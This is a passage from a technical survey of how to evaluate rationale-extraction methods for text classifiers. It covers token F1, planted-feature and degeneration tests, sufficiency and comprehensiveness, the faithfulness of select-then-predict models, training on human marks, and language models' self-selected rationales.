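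Degeneration allows a different test because the extractor's signal remains when the test text is clean. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) induced this failure in *FR*, using the decorrelated palate reviews. They first trained the extractor to select the first token of positive reviews and omit it from negative ones, stopping once its choice matched the label for a set share of reviews. They then added an untrained predictor and trained the two together as usual. The predictor could now get many labels right by checking whether the first token had been selected.

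The table gives accuracy followed by F1. Liu and colleagues added the MCD results in 2023 and copied the others from the earlier paper.

| Initial match between first-token selection and label | RNP | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No induced skew | 90.0 / 65.5 | 89.7 / 67.0 | – |
| About 63% | 87.2 / 43.9 | 84.0 / 59.6 | – |
| About 66% | 83.9 / 42.7 | 81.5 / 63.4 | 84.6 / 62.6 |
| About 71% | 84.1 / 10.8 | 88.3 / 58.1 | 81.1 / 61.4 |
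| About 75% | 87.6 / 8.8 | 84.8 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 63.1 |

As the skew grew from about 66% to about 75%, RNP's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6%, while its F1 fell from 42.7 to 8.8. The rise in accuracy is probably noise, since accuracy was also 87.2% with the mildest skew. From accuracy alone, an evaluator would have no reason to suspect that the last of the skewed models was much worse than the first, but F1 makes the difference obvious. A random selection of the same length would have an F1 of about 13.5, so the most skewed model did worse than chance.

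This is the strongest experimental evidence for the score. The reviews, human marks, architecture and training settings were the same for every RNP model in the table, and only the extractor's starting point differed. The share of text selected also hardly changed, from 13.1% with the mildest skew to 14.7% with the strongest. Neither incomplete marks nor a different selection length can therefore explain the collapse.

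An F1 close to zero still doesn't show what went wrong, because a model that selected only comments about appearance would also score that low. The final accuracy of 87.6% is well above the initial match of 75.5%, so the two networks must have strengthened the first-token signal or learned another one during joint training. Counting how often the extractor selects the first token in each class would help distinguish these two possibilities.

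*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* introduced a related test that skews the predictor instead. The predictor is first trained on only the opening sentence of each review, which usually describes the beer's appearance, and then both networks are trained normally. After 20 epochs (passes through the data) of this initial training, RNP had an F1 of 0.6 out of 100 on palate but was still 75.6% accurate. On aroma, increasing the initial training from 10 to 20 epochs lowered F1 from 61.5 to 11.0 and accuracy from 82.6% to 76.8%. The problem is visible in accuracy here, but much clearer in F1. A later paper, *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), uses both the skewed-extractor and skewed-predictor tests.

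### Spurious features that the extractor creates

This kind of failure can occur without anyone planting a clue or skewing a network. An extractor can create a spurious correlation in data that had none, as Liu and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the 2025 study in which a predictor learned from random fragments of reviews.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop does not help predict the label. Early in training, the extractor happens to select a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones. Of the 80 rationales with a full stop, 75% come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to associate full stops with positive labels, which rewards the extractor for selecting them from more of the positive reviews.

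Liu and colleagues test for such patterns with an attacker, a second extractor that selects text to make the predictor give the wrong label. The attacker can fool a predictor that treats full stops as praise by selecting just a full stop from a negative review. This is harder if the predictor has learned to recognise real praise, since many negative reviews contain none. Against ordinary RNP, the attacker succeeded for a very high share of the beer reviews.

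Their method, A2I, also uses the attacker in training, teaching the predictor to give each class a probability of one half when it sees the attacker's selection. The attacker's success rate then fell to around 50%, about what random predictions would produce. This is limited evidence, because A2I trains the predictor to be undecided about these selections. A successful attack also does not prove that the predictor relies on a meaningless pattern. A review that is positive about a beer's appearance may contain real criticism of its taste, which the attacker can select.

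Mixed reviews raise the further worry that A2I could teach the predictor to ignore real praise. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the shares of positive and negative reviews that contain praise. In the worst case, where the attacker selects praise whenever a negative review contains it, the predictor's probability of "positive" for praise settles at

$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}.$$

If all the positive reviews and a quarter of the negative ones contain praise, this value is 0.9. It cannot fall below 0.75 if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

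Adding A2I to RNP raised F1 in all nine beer settings (three aspects at three selection lengths), by 0.9 to 9.0 points and by 4.4 on average. The largest gain was on appearance with about 10% of the text selected, where F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points. These results fit the view that F1 rises when a model relies less on meaningless patterns, but all come from a single random seed. The gain in every setting is some reassurance, though the settings share much of their data and are not independent trials.

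Overlap can also give credit for this kind of pattern. If the human marks include punctuation, an extractor that signals "positive" by selecting the full stop at the end of the aroma sentence would have 100% precision but very low recall, which is another reason not to report precision alone.

The same study includes synthetic graphs (networks of connected points), where the correct rationale does not depend on annotators. In one dataset, BA2Motifs, a small pattern of points attached to each graph determines its class. RNP classified 95.2% of these graphs correctly, but its F1 against the true pattern was only 36.4. With A2I, F1 was 40.0 and accuracy did not change. The difference of 3.6 points is less than twice its standard error over five seeds, so the improvement is uncertain. The gap between accuracy and F1 shows that a model can predict almost perfectly while mostly selecting the wrong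 parts of the input, even when the right parts are known with certainty.

### Asking people to guess the aspect

People can also check a rationale without marking the text first. Chang and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk only the words that a model had selected and asked which aspect of the beer the words described. If a model trained on aroma had selected comments about palate, the workers would tend to guess wrong. The test used 400 reviews for each of three aspects, taken from the half of the data in which the aspects' ratings were least correlated. At rationale lengths of 10, 20 and 30 words, it compared RNP, INVRAT and 3PLAYER, which tries to leave no useful information in the unselected text.

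Workers guessed correctly most often for INVRAT in every case. INVRAT also has the highest F1 in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is aroma with 10 words, where 3PLAYER's F1 is 32.6 and INVRAT's is 32.4, effectively a tie.

The agreement is reassuring but not surprising, because the sentence-level marks in the beer data also record which aspect a passage discusses. Neither measure requires the selection to contain an opinion. One review includes the words "as for aroma", which reveal the aspect but not whether the reviewer liked the smell. Asking workers to guess the label as well would fix this. The test is still useful for data without human marks. It can catch selections that cover the wrong aspect or contain only meaningless punctuation, since a worker who sees only a comma has to guess at random.

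### Adding a planted-feature test to an evaluation

1. **Choose two planted features, one short and one longer.** A comma or full stop is enough to test whether a model takes the bait. A neutral phrase of five words gives F1 more room to respond. By the earlier calculation, selecting the whole phrase would cost RNP about 12 points per palate review instead of 2.4.

2. **Give every document one of two versions.** Only the choice between the versions should carry information about the label. Put the feature away from the passages that people marked, because a penalty for fragmented selections encourages the model to select neighbouring words too. Zhang and colleagues left out the appearance aspect because the opening sentence, where they planted the punctuation, is usually about appearance.

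3. **Train each method twice.** In one training set, let the planted version match the label 80% of the time. In the other, assign the versions at random. This is a better control than clean text, because both models see the same extra tokens. Use the same seeds and settings for both.

4. **Assign the versions at random in the validation set.** Otherwise, choosing settings by validation accuracy favours models that rely on the planted feature. Chang and colleagues did this, while Zhang and colleagues kept the 80% match.

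5. **Make three copies of the annotated test set.** Leave one clean, add the version that matches the label to the second, and add the opposite version to the third. Count planted tokens as unannotated when computing F1.

6. **Report the share of planted tokens selected next to F1, precision, recall and accuracy.** Do this for each copy of the test set and each class, over at least five seeds. A large difference in accuracy between the second and third copies means that the planted feature affects the model's predictions, which a deletion test can examine further.

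7. **Compare the loss of F1 with the selection of planted tokens.** Measure the loss against the model from the randomly assigned training set. If the methods that select the most planted tokens also lose the most F1, the score detects features of that size in that dataset. If they don't, use the selection rate to judge reliance on the feature, and don't treat a high F1 as evidence against it.

8. **Test for degeneration separately.** Train the extractor to signal the label with the first token, stop at several levels of accuracy, and then train both networks normally. Include a run without the skew. Report F1 and accuracy for every level, along with how often the final extractor selects the first token in each class.

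## Checking whether the model used the tokens it selected

The planted-feature tests work because the researcher knows in advance which tokens a model might wrongly rely on. In ordinary text nobody knows this, and human annotations don't reveal it, so DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with them as evidence of plausibility only.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that evaluations of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels. People cannot tell whether an explanation reports a model's reasoning correctly, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Human labels also reflect what a model should have done, while an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

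One of their examples is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Suppose the explanation highlights "two earlier convictions", but the program actually relied on the defendant's address. Lawyers who marked the case file would probably mark the convictions too, so the explanation would have a high F1. An explanation that highlighted the address would correctly show what the program used but have an F1 of zero. Anyone who chose the explanation with the higher overlap would give the judge the misleading one.

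Showing that explanations help users does not prove that the model used the highlighted tokens either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

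### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers usually test for reliance by deleting text and running the model again. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to class $j$, its prediction for the full text $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x \setminus r$ the text without it. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j.$$

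Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the rationale alone produces nearly the same prediction. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model loses confidence without the rationale. (Some later papers subtract the first difference from 1, so that higher is better for both. It is worth checking which version a table uses.)

The table applies both measures to a hypothetical classifier that has read the smoky-bar beer review and predicted a positive aroma label. The two rows are competing explanations of that prediction.

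| Highlighted words | Did people mark them? | Full text | Only these words | Without these words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "malty cherry whiff" | Yes | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "very smooth" | No | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The first explanation wins on overlap and the second on both deletion measures. This classifier seems to judge aroma by remarks about the palate.

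Some explanation methods give every token a score instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

### Where agreement and reliance part ways

The two kinds of evidence conflict on the movie reviews in ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues trained one BERT-based classifier and scored the tokens in each review in three ways. Attention weights come from inside the network. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's representation. LIME makes many altered copies of the text, records the classifier's predictions on them and fits a simple model to those predictions. The first column below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures agreement with human marks across all cut-offs.

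| Token scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention matches the human annotations best but has the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME has the highest comprehensiveness, but it matches the annotations barely better than random scores do. All the rows are for the same classifier, so the differences come from the explanations.

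In ERASER, LIME has higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention agrees better with human annotations on five. LIME leads on both measures on the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI. Evidence Inference and BoolQ add little to the comparison because the classifiers performed poorly on them and no method's comprehensiveness reached 0.05. LIME may also have an advantage in any deletion test, since it computes its scores by deleting words and measuring how the prediction changes.

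Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, found a similar split on the movie reviews with newer methods. The two-player model they tested uses the select-then-predict design of Lei and colleagues. Shapley value sampling estimates each token's contribution by adding tokens in many different orders. Their own method, RTP, uses one network that classifies the full text and scores every token in the same pass. It learns the scores from how its prediction changes when it keeps or removes the high-scoring tokens, but it never trains its classifier on those altered texts. For the F1 column, each method selected as many tokens as people had marked.

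| Method | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player model | 0.508 | 0.210 | −0.024 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.426 | 0.827 | −0.029 |
| RTP | 0.544 | 0.851 | −0.029 |

The two-player model beats Shapley sampling on overlap but has about a quarter of its comprehensiveness. However, the two rows describe different classifiers, and a two-player predictor normally receives only the rationale, so the rest of the review plays no direct part in its original prediction. Its comprehensiveness will still be low if it can recognise the verdict from the rest of the review when the rationale is deleted. RTP has the best result in both columns, which is further evidence that an explanation can agree with people and pass a deletion test.

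### How human rationales fare

If human marks were a good guide to what models rely on, they would do well on deletion tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested this on six datasets with four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. Removing the tokens people had marked lowered the confidence of RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average. In five of the six datasets, the marks were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, perhaps because a stronger model uses more context.

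Annotators caused some of the failures. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only the first. Deleting that attack lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, because the second was enough for the model to classify the comment as an attack.

In other cases the marks were fine and the model was at fault. One pair of sentences describes a man who "sits" on a couch and then a man who is "laying" on it. The two verbs are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model lost almost all its confidence when given only those words.

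A third problem comes from the model's default answer. People marked nothing in comments that contained no attack, and the model predicted "no attack" for an empty text anyway. An empty rationale therefore looked almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this with the difference between the full text and an empty one, $D = m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j$. In terms of the definitions above, their normalised measures are

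$$1 - \frac{\text{sufficiency}}{D} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\text{comprehensiveness}}{D},$$

with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. Higher is better for both. Take a model that gives 0.90 to the full text and 0.70 to an empty one, so that $D = 0.20$. A comprehensiveness of 0.10 becomes 0.50, since removing the rationale undid half of what the text contributed. If the model had given only 0.50 to the empty text, the same 0.10 would become 0.25. On FEVER, this correction removed most of an apparent difference in comprehensiveness between the two classes. On the movie reviews the difference remained.

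These results show weaknesses in both overlap and deletion tests. Human annotations are an unreliable guide to which tokens a model uses, but a poor deletion score does not prove that the annotated tokens are bad reasons for the label.

### Weaknesses of deletion tests

Deleting words produces texts unlike those the model saw in training. A string such as "sits laying" may lower the model's confidence because it is odd, regardless of the information it carries. Kamp and colleagues found similar sufficiency scores whether they deleted the unmarked words or replaced them with a mask token, so the choice between the two matters less, but both still produce strange input.

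Retraining the model on the shortened texts avoids the problem that they look unlike its training data. Carton and colleagues did this with texts reduced to the tokens that people had marked, and accuracy rose on four of the six datasets compared with a model trained only on full texts. But the retrained model is a different model, so its accuracy shows how much information the marked tokens contain, not whether the original model used them.

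Repetition also distorts comprehensiveness. If a film review states its verdict five times, deleting the two statements a model relied on may not lower its confidence. Carton and colleagues tested for repetition by removing a growing random share of the marked words from each human rationale. On movie reviews, the remaining marked words stayed sufficient even after many had been removed, while comprehensiveness dropped quickly as the removed words returned to the rest of the text. This suggests that many of the marked words repeat one another.

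The scores also depend on details unrelated to the explanation, such as how long the model was trained. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency of the human marks on FEVER kept fluctuating. Sufficiency is also based on the model's confidence, and a change in confidence need not match a change in accuracy. On Carton and colleagues' scale, where 1 is best, human marks had a sufficiency of 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC. Showing the model only the marked text lowered its accuracy considerably on e-SNLI but raised it on MultiRC.

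Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly measures the influence of the words outside the rationale. These words raised BERT's confidence in the correct label on average across their tasks, but tended to lower the confidence of ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. The same human-marked rationale can therefore score better or worse depending on how the model handles context. Sufficiency is most useful for comparing explanations of one model, and much less useful for comparing models.

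### The reply that the design guarantees faithfulness

Researchers who build select-then-predict models can argue that they don't need these checks, because their predictor receives only the selected words. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) takes this position in its title. It proposes FRESH, in which importance scores determine the selection and a separately trained classifier reads only the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues accordingly report only agreement with human annotations for such models.

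The exclusion guarantee covers the predictor but not the extractor, which reads the whole text. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) build a model in steps to show how much the guarantee fails to rule out.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts. Nobody knows how it reaches its decisions.
2. Build an extractor that runs this classifier first. If the decision is "positive", it selects the most positive words in the text, and if "negative", the most negative ones.
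3. Train a predictor to recover the decision from the selected words.
4. Train a single neural network to imitate the extractor from step 2, so that no separate classifier is visible.

In the resulting model, the opaque classifier from step 1 makes the decision, and the selected words only convey it to the predictor. The model still looks like any other select-then-predict model, and it selects words that a person would find reasonable.

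The signal here consists of sensible words, unlike in ordinary degeneration. For example, suppose the marked passage in a beer review is "lovely cherry smell but faint and stale", and a hidden classifier judges aroma by the brewery's name. For a famous brewery, the extractor selects "lovely cherry smell" and the predictor predicts "positive". For an unknown one, the extractor selects "faint and stale" and the predictor predicts "negative". Each selection consists of three of the seven marked tokens, so both have a precision of 100% and an F1 of 0.60, even though neither includes the brewery's name, which determined the prediction.

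Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a dominant selector. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly predicts a negative review because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. An extractor trained on human annotations will avoid "Iran", which few annotators would give as a reason, and select "disappointed" instead. Someone reading the explanation would conclude that the model had misinterpreted "disappointed", when "Iran" had actually caused the prediction.

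Nothing discourages the predictor from relying on the extractor's choice of tokens. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. The word alone is a weak clue, since some reviewers write that they were not disappointed. If the extractor selects it in 55 of the negative reviews and 5 of the positive ones, 92% of the rationales containing the word come from negative reviews, so the extractor's selection has made the word a strong clue.

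### Looking for hidden decisions

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real models show signs of such signalling. They trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from the mask alone, which is the pattern of selected and unselected positions without the words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Chance | Design of Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
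| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

The mask usually carried some information about the decision. On three of the four datasets, it carried less with FRESH, whose two parts are trained separately. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor used the pattern. The pattern of human marks can also reveal the label. In e-SNLI, people marked close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones, so a mask classifier would probably beat chance on human marks too. Running the classifier on both human and model masks would show how much of the signal is specific to the model. The test also cannot detect a signal carried by the choice of words, as in the brewery example.

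Changing words outside the rationale is a more direct test, provided that the extractor runs again afterwards. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal the problem in the first model, and swapping the breweries would reveal it in the second. A sufficiency test cannot detect either problem, because the predictor gives the same answer to the rationale whether or not an earlier decision shaped it.

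Zheng and colleagues ran a general version of this test on short film reviews with two select-then-predict models. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a close synonym, for example "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91. The researchers then counted how often a model's selection changed when its prediction did not.

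The selection changed after 33.5% of replacements in the model that gives words a continuous weight, and after 22.6% in the model that either selects or rejects each word. In the first model, about 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away. Zheng and colleagues also showed graduate students with machine-learning experience ten real selections, then asked them to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would produce.

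The experiment shows that words outside the rationale regularly influence which words are selected, and that people with relevant training could not predict how. This instability does not prove a hidden decision, since a review may contain several equally good reasons. But it does mean that "faithful by construction" is true only of the step from rationale to prediction and remains unproven for the model as a whole.

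Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution reverses the order, so that a classifier first decides on the full text and an extractor then selects words. The extractor can therefore no longer influence the decision. The system then checks that the classifier makes the same decision from the selected words alone. This shows that those words would have been enough for the decision, but not that they produced it.

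### Training on human marks

A developer can raise overlap by training a model to reproduce human marks. In a select-then-predict model, this also changes which tokens the predictor receives. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design with and without human marks. On e-SNLI, the marks raised token F1 from 0.379 to 0.692, while classification performance rose only from 0.903 to 0.917. The predictor then works from more of the words that people marked. But the extractor can still decide on a label first and then choose among those words, and training on human marks makes this harder to detect.

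Training an ordinary classifier on human marks may change little except its explanation. Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech in the HateXplain posts and added a penalty for any mismatch between its attention weights and the human marks. In their main experiments, the penalty applied to a single attention head, which also supplied the explanation. BERT has 144 heads, so the other 143 could still attend to any tokens that helped the classification.

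Adding the penalty raised that head's token F1 from 0.122 to 0.648, while classification F1 barely changed, from 0.671 to 0.683. The next table compares their method, SRA, with two BERT models from the earlier study that introduced HateXplain.

| Model | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, earlier form of attention training | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
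| SRA | 0.651 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Compared with ordinary BERT, SRA's F1 is 0.154 higher, its sufficiency is better and its comprehensiveness is slightly worse. The drop in comprehensiveness is only about one and a half times SRA's standard deviation across seeds, so it may be noise, but there is no evidence here that the classifier came to depend more on the highlighted words. A simpler explanation for the better sufficiency is that words people consider hateful are probably enough for a confident prediction when a classifier sees nothing else, whether or not it relies on them in the full post.

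Results on Portuguese Instagram comments are similar. SRA had a token F1 of 0.745 and a comprehensiveness of 0.454. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, had a token F1 of 0.683 and a comprehensiveness of 0.846 when it explained an ordinary classifier built on the same Portuguese language model. Eilertsen and colleagues describe SRA's explanations as both more faithful and closer to human ones, but their figures support the claim about closeness to human explanations much better than the claim about faithfulness.

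Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control missing from earlier studies of attention training. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, directing attention either to the words that people had marked or to an equal number of random words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. Attention training often improved classification, especially with only 100 or 200 training examples, but random words frequently helped as much as the marked ones.

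The researchers suspect that the extra penalty acts as noise and keeps the model from memorising its training data. They shuffled the labels so that a model could improve only by memorising them. Models with either kind of attention training failed to learn the shuffled labels, while ordinary models began to overfit. Better accuracy after training on human marks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use the marked words.

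They also applied SHAP to the trained models. When attention matched the human marks more closely, the SHAP explanations did not. Overlap computed from attention can apparently rise without any change in an independent estimate of what the model relies on.

A further experiment limits this conclusion. The researchers changed the punctuation in part of the training data so that exclamation marks signalled positive film reviews and question marks negative ones. With 75% of the reviews changed, ordinary BERT had a classification F1 of 0.55 on normal reviews. The best training on human annotations raised this to 0.83, while the same training on random words raised it only to 0.57. The human annotations had evidently made BERT less dependent on the punctuation, but they didn't remove the dependence, because F1 was still at most 0.01 on reviews with the punctuation reversed. The benefit also varied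 with the form of the penalty, and one form did no better with human annotations than with random words. The SHAP explanations didn't reflect the improvement, so an unchanged SHAP explanation doesn't prove that reliance is unchanged.

Human-marked passages can also serve as extra training texts. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) added 96,679 marked passages to a training set of 87,252 cancer pathology reports. The accuracy of their simpler model rose from 88.5% to 88.8%. Adding the same number of full reports instead raised it to 90.3%. The model's explanations covered slightly more of the human marks when it was trained with the passages than with the extra reports. Filtering out passages with poor sufficiency scores did not help consistently, which is another reason not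 to use sufficiency as a general measure of a rationale's quality.

### Rationales that language models select for themselves

A general-purpose language model can classify a text and then list the words that support its answer. The answer can still depend on words the model did not list, so the exclusion guarantee does not apply.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral on sentences from film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and on English news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. Each model classified a text, and if it answered correctly, the researchers asked it which words its answer was based on. They compared these words with the words human annotators had marked and with those picked out by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces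 the output back through the network to the input. They then masked each set of words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. On the English film sentences, the models' own selections had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60 with the human marks, except for Mixtral's, which had 0.32 to 0.35. LRP's agreement with the human marks was slight at best. On the harder forced labour task, the models' kappa with the human marks ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the type of evidence.

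Masking did not reproduce this ranking. Masking the tokens marked by humans, selected by the models themselves or selected by LRP lowered the probability by comparable amounts, and which set lowered it most varied with the task and model. Selections that agreed much better with the human annotations were therefore not consistently more faithful.

The comparison may understate how well LRP identified what mattered, because LRP often gave its highest scores to words in the instructions, which the researchers did not mask. The models explained only their correct answers, and an explanation of a mistake may be less reliable. Without a maximum length, the models selected about 80% of the tokens in the film sentences, where people had marked about 30%, so Brandl and Eberle set a maximum for each sentence based on the human marks. F1 would have been misleading without this maximum, since a random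 80% of the tokens would have an F1 of about 0.44. All four models are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may explain themselves better or simply imitate human annotators better.

Other studies disagree on the ranking. Kamp and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fayyaz and colleagues, in which methods that score tokens from outside the model were more faithful than the models' own explanations and agreed better with people. Brandl and Eberle cite a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Huang and colleagues, in which no method was clearly more faithful than the others. The outcome seems to depend on the scoring method and the prompt.

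A model can agree closely with human annotators without any insight into its own workings. The annotators answered nearly the same question as "Which words support a positive verdict?", and a capable model can answer that from the text. An evaluator could check this by giving a different model the text and the label and asking for the supporting words. If those words match the human annotations equally well, the first model's agreement is not evidence about how it reached its answer.

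### What to report beside F1

It is most useful to test first whether the model relied on the selected tokens. If the explanation passes, its overlap with human annotations is informative about the model, and low overlap suggests that the model uses reasons people would reject. If it fails, the overlap describes only the explanation. In either case, evaluators should separate correct predictions from wrong ones, because human annotations support the true label and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may differ from them for good reason.

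| Kind of model | Measures to report beside F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with a separate explanation method | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness at several lengths, normalised by the empty text. Give the same figures for random words and for the human marks, and compare explanations only within one classifier. |
| Select-then-predict model | How often the selection and the prediction change when unselected words change and the extractor runs again. Add the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the mask, for the model's masks and for human ones. |
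| Classifier trained on human marks | The results of the same classifier trained without marks and with random words. Compute comprehensiveness and overlap with an explanation method that played no part in training, and test accuracy on texts where a known shortcut is reversed. |
| Language model that selects its own rationale | The prompt, any limit on length and the share of text selected. Report the change in the answer's probability after masking the selected words, beside random words and another model's selection for the same label. |

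## What matching token by token gets wrong

Token F1 is flawed even as a measure of agreement with people, because it treats every token as separate and equally important. People usually give their reasons in phrases, and some words in a phrase matter much more than others.

### When one reason is enough

A model can lose recall by leaving out redundant reasons. In the restaurant comment that Liu and colleagues used to criticise MMI, "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half shows that the verdict is positive. If an annotator marks all 11 words and a model selects only the first five, its precision is 100%, but its recall is 45% and its F1 is 0.63.

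A predictor may not need all the words that humans marked. Liu and colleagues took the marked words in beer reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained RNP predictor. Accuracy rose with the share of marked words that remained, but more slowly once that share passed about 60%.

Missing words matter more when the marked passages complement one another. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested this on MultiRC, where an answer usually depends on several sentences. A BERT model trained on full texts was right 68% of the time when given the full text and 74% when given only the human-marked parts. Removing about 40% of the marked tokens at random cancelled this gain, while adding the same number of unmarked tokens did much less harm. The F1 scores differ less, at 0.75 after the removal and 0.83 after the addition.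 Recall therefore deserves extra weight on a task like MultiRC, but not on reviews that repeat their verdict.

An evaluator can allow for redundancy by asking annotators to mark each sufficient reason separately, then scoring the selection against each one and keeping the best score. Selecting either half of the restaurant comment would then give an F1 of 1. This rule gives no credit for finding further reasons, so it doesn't suit someone who needs all the evidence, such as a doctor looking for every reported side effect.

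### Filler words and a missing "not"

Human annotations often include words that aren't part of the reason. *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) discusses a sentence from the beer annotations whose writer has tried several beers of one variety and hasn't "really been taken by any of them". The annotation covers all 18 words, although only the last eight express an opinion. A model that selects those eight has a recall of 44%, the same as a model that selects the first eight, which contain no opinion.

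Wagner and Foster leave function words, such as "the" and "of", out of their scoring. This stops a model from losing recall over grammatical filler, but it still counts uninformative content words such as "variety". It can also remove an important word, "not", which many lists of function words include.

Suppose an annotator marks the whole of "The beer does not smell good". A selection that omits only "not" has the same precision (100%) and recall (83%) as one that omits only "the", even though leaving out "not" makes the sentence read as praise.

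Weighting words differently does not necessarily help. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), which describes how to train a system that retrieves evidence, weights marked words by part of speech. Nouns and verbs count 1.0, adjectives 0.9, particles 0.5, auxiliary verbs 0.4 and determiners 0.2. "Not" is a particle in the usual tagging scheme. If an evaluator used these weights for scoring, the six words would total 4.0, and a model that missed only "not" would have a recall of 88%, higher than without weights. It is more useful to count how often a model selects an opinion word but leaves out the negation that reverses it.

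### Reasons that depend on a combination of words

Some labels depend on how words relate to one another. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) gives the example of "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", which contradict each other because "women" contrasts with "men" and "running" contrasts with "walking".

If a person marks those four words, a model that selects "women" and "men" gets 100% precision and 50% recall. A model that selects "women" and "walking" gets the same scores, even though those two words don't contradict each other.

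Ray Choudhury and colleagues had three annotators link phrases across 7,071 pairs of texts and name the relation between the linked phrases. Scoring links instead of tokens would give the two models different scores, because "women" and "men" form one of the two marked links, while "women" and "walking" form neither.

Exact matching of links would be too strict. In the part of the collection from SNLI, the source of e-SNLI's sentence pairs, all three annotators marked exactly the same link between longer phrases in 3,225 cases. Requiring only one shared token at each end raised the count to 5,617. Link scoring also needs a model that produces links, but most extractors only select words.

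### Reasons that no word states

A label may depend on something missing from the text. "We had lunch in that restaurant last week" is neutral because it contains no opinion, so the annotators marked nothing. "All workers joined for a dinner" doesn't settle whether "All workers joined for a French dinner" is true. A person can mark "French", but the reason for the label is that nothing in the first sentence corresponds to it. A model that always selected unusual adjectives would match the mark perfectly without comparing the sentences.

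Other reasons depend on what readers already know. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate-speech detection, includes a post saying that girls who join the Boy Scouts should bring sandwiches "like real women". The insult relies on a stereotype that the post never states. Five people rated how well a model's highlighted words matched what a person would choose, and their ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5.

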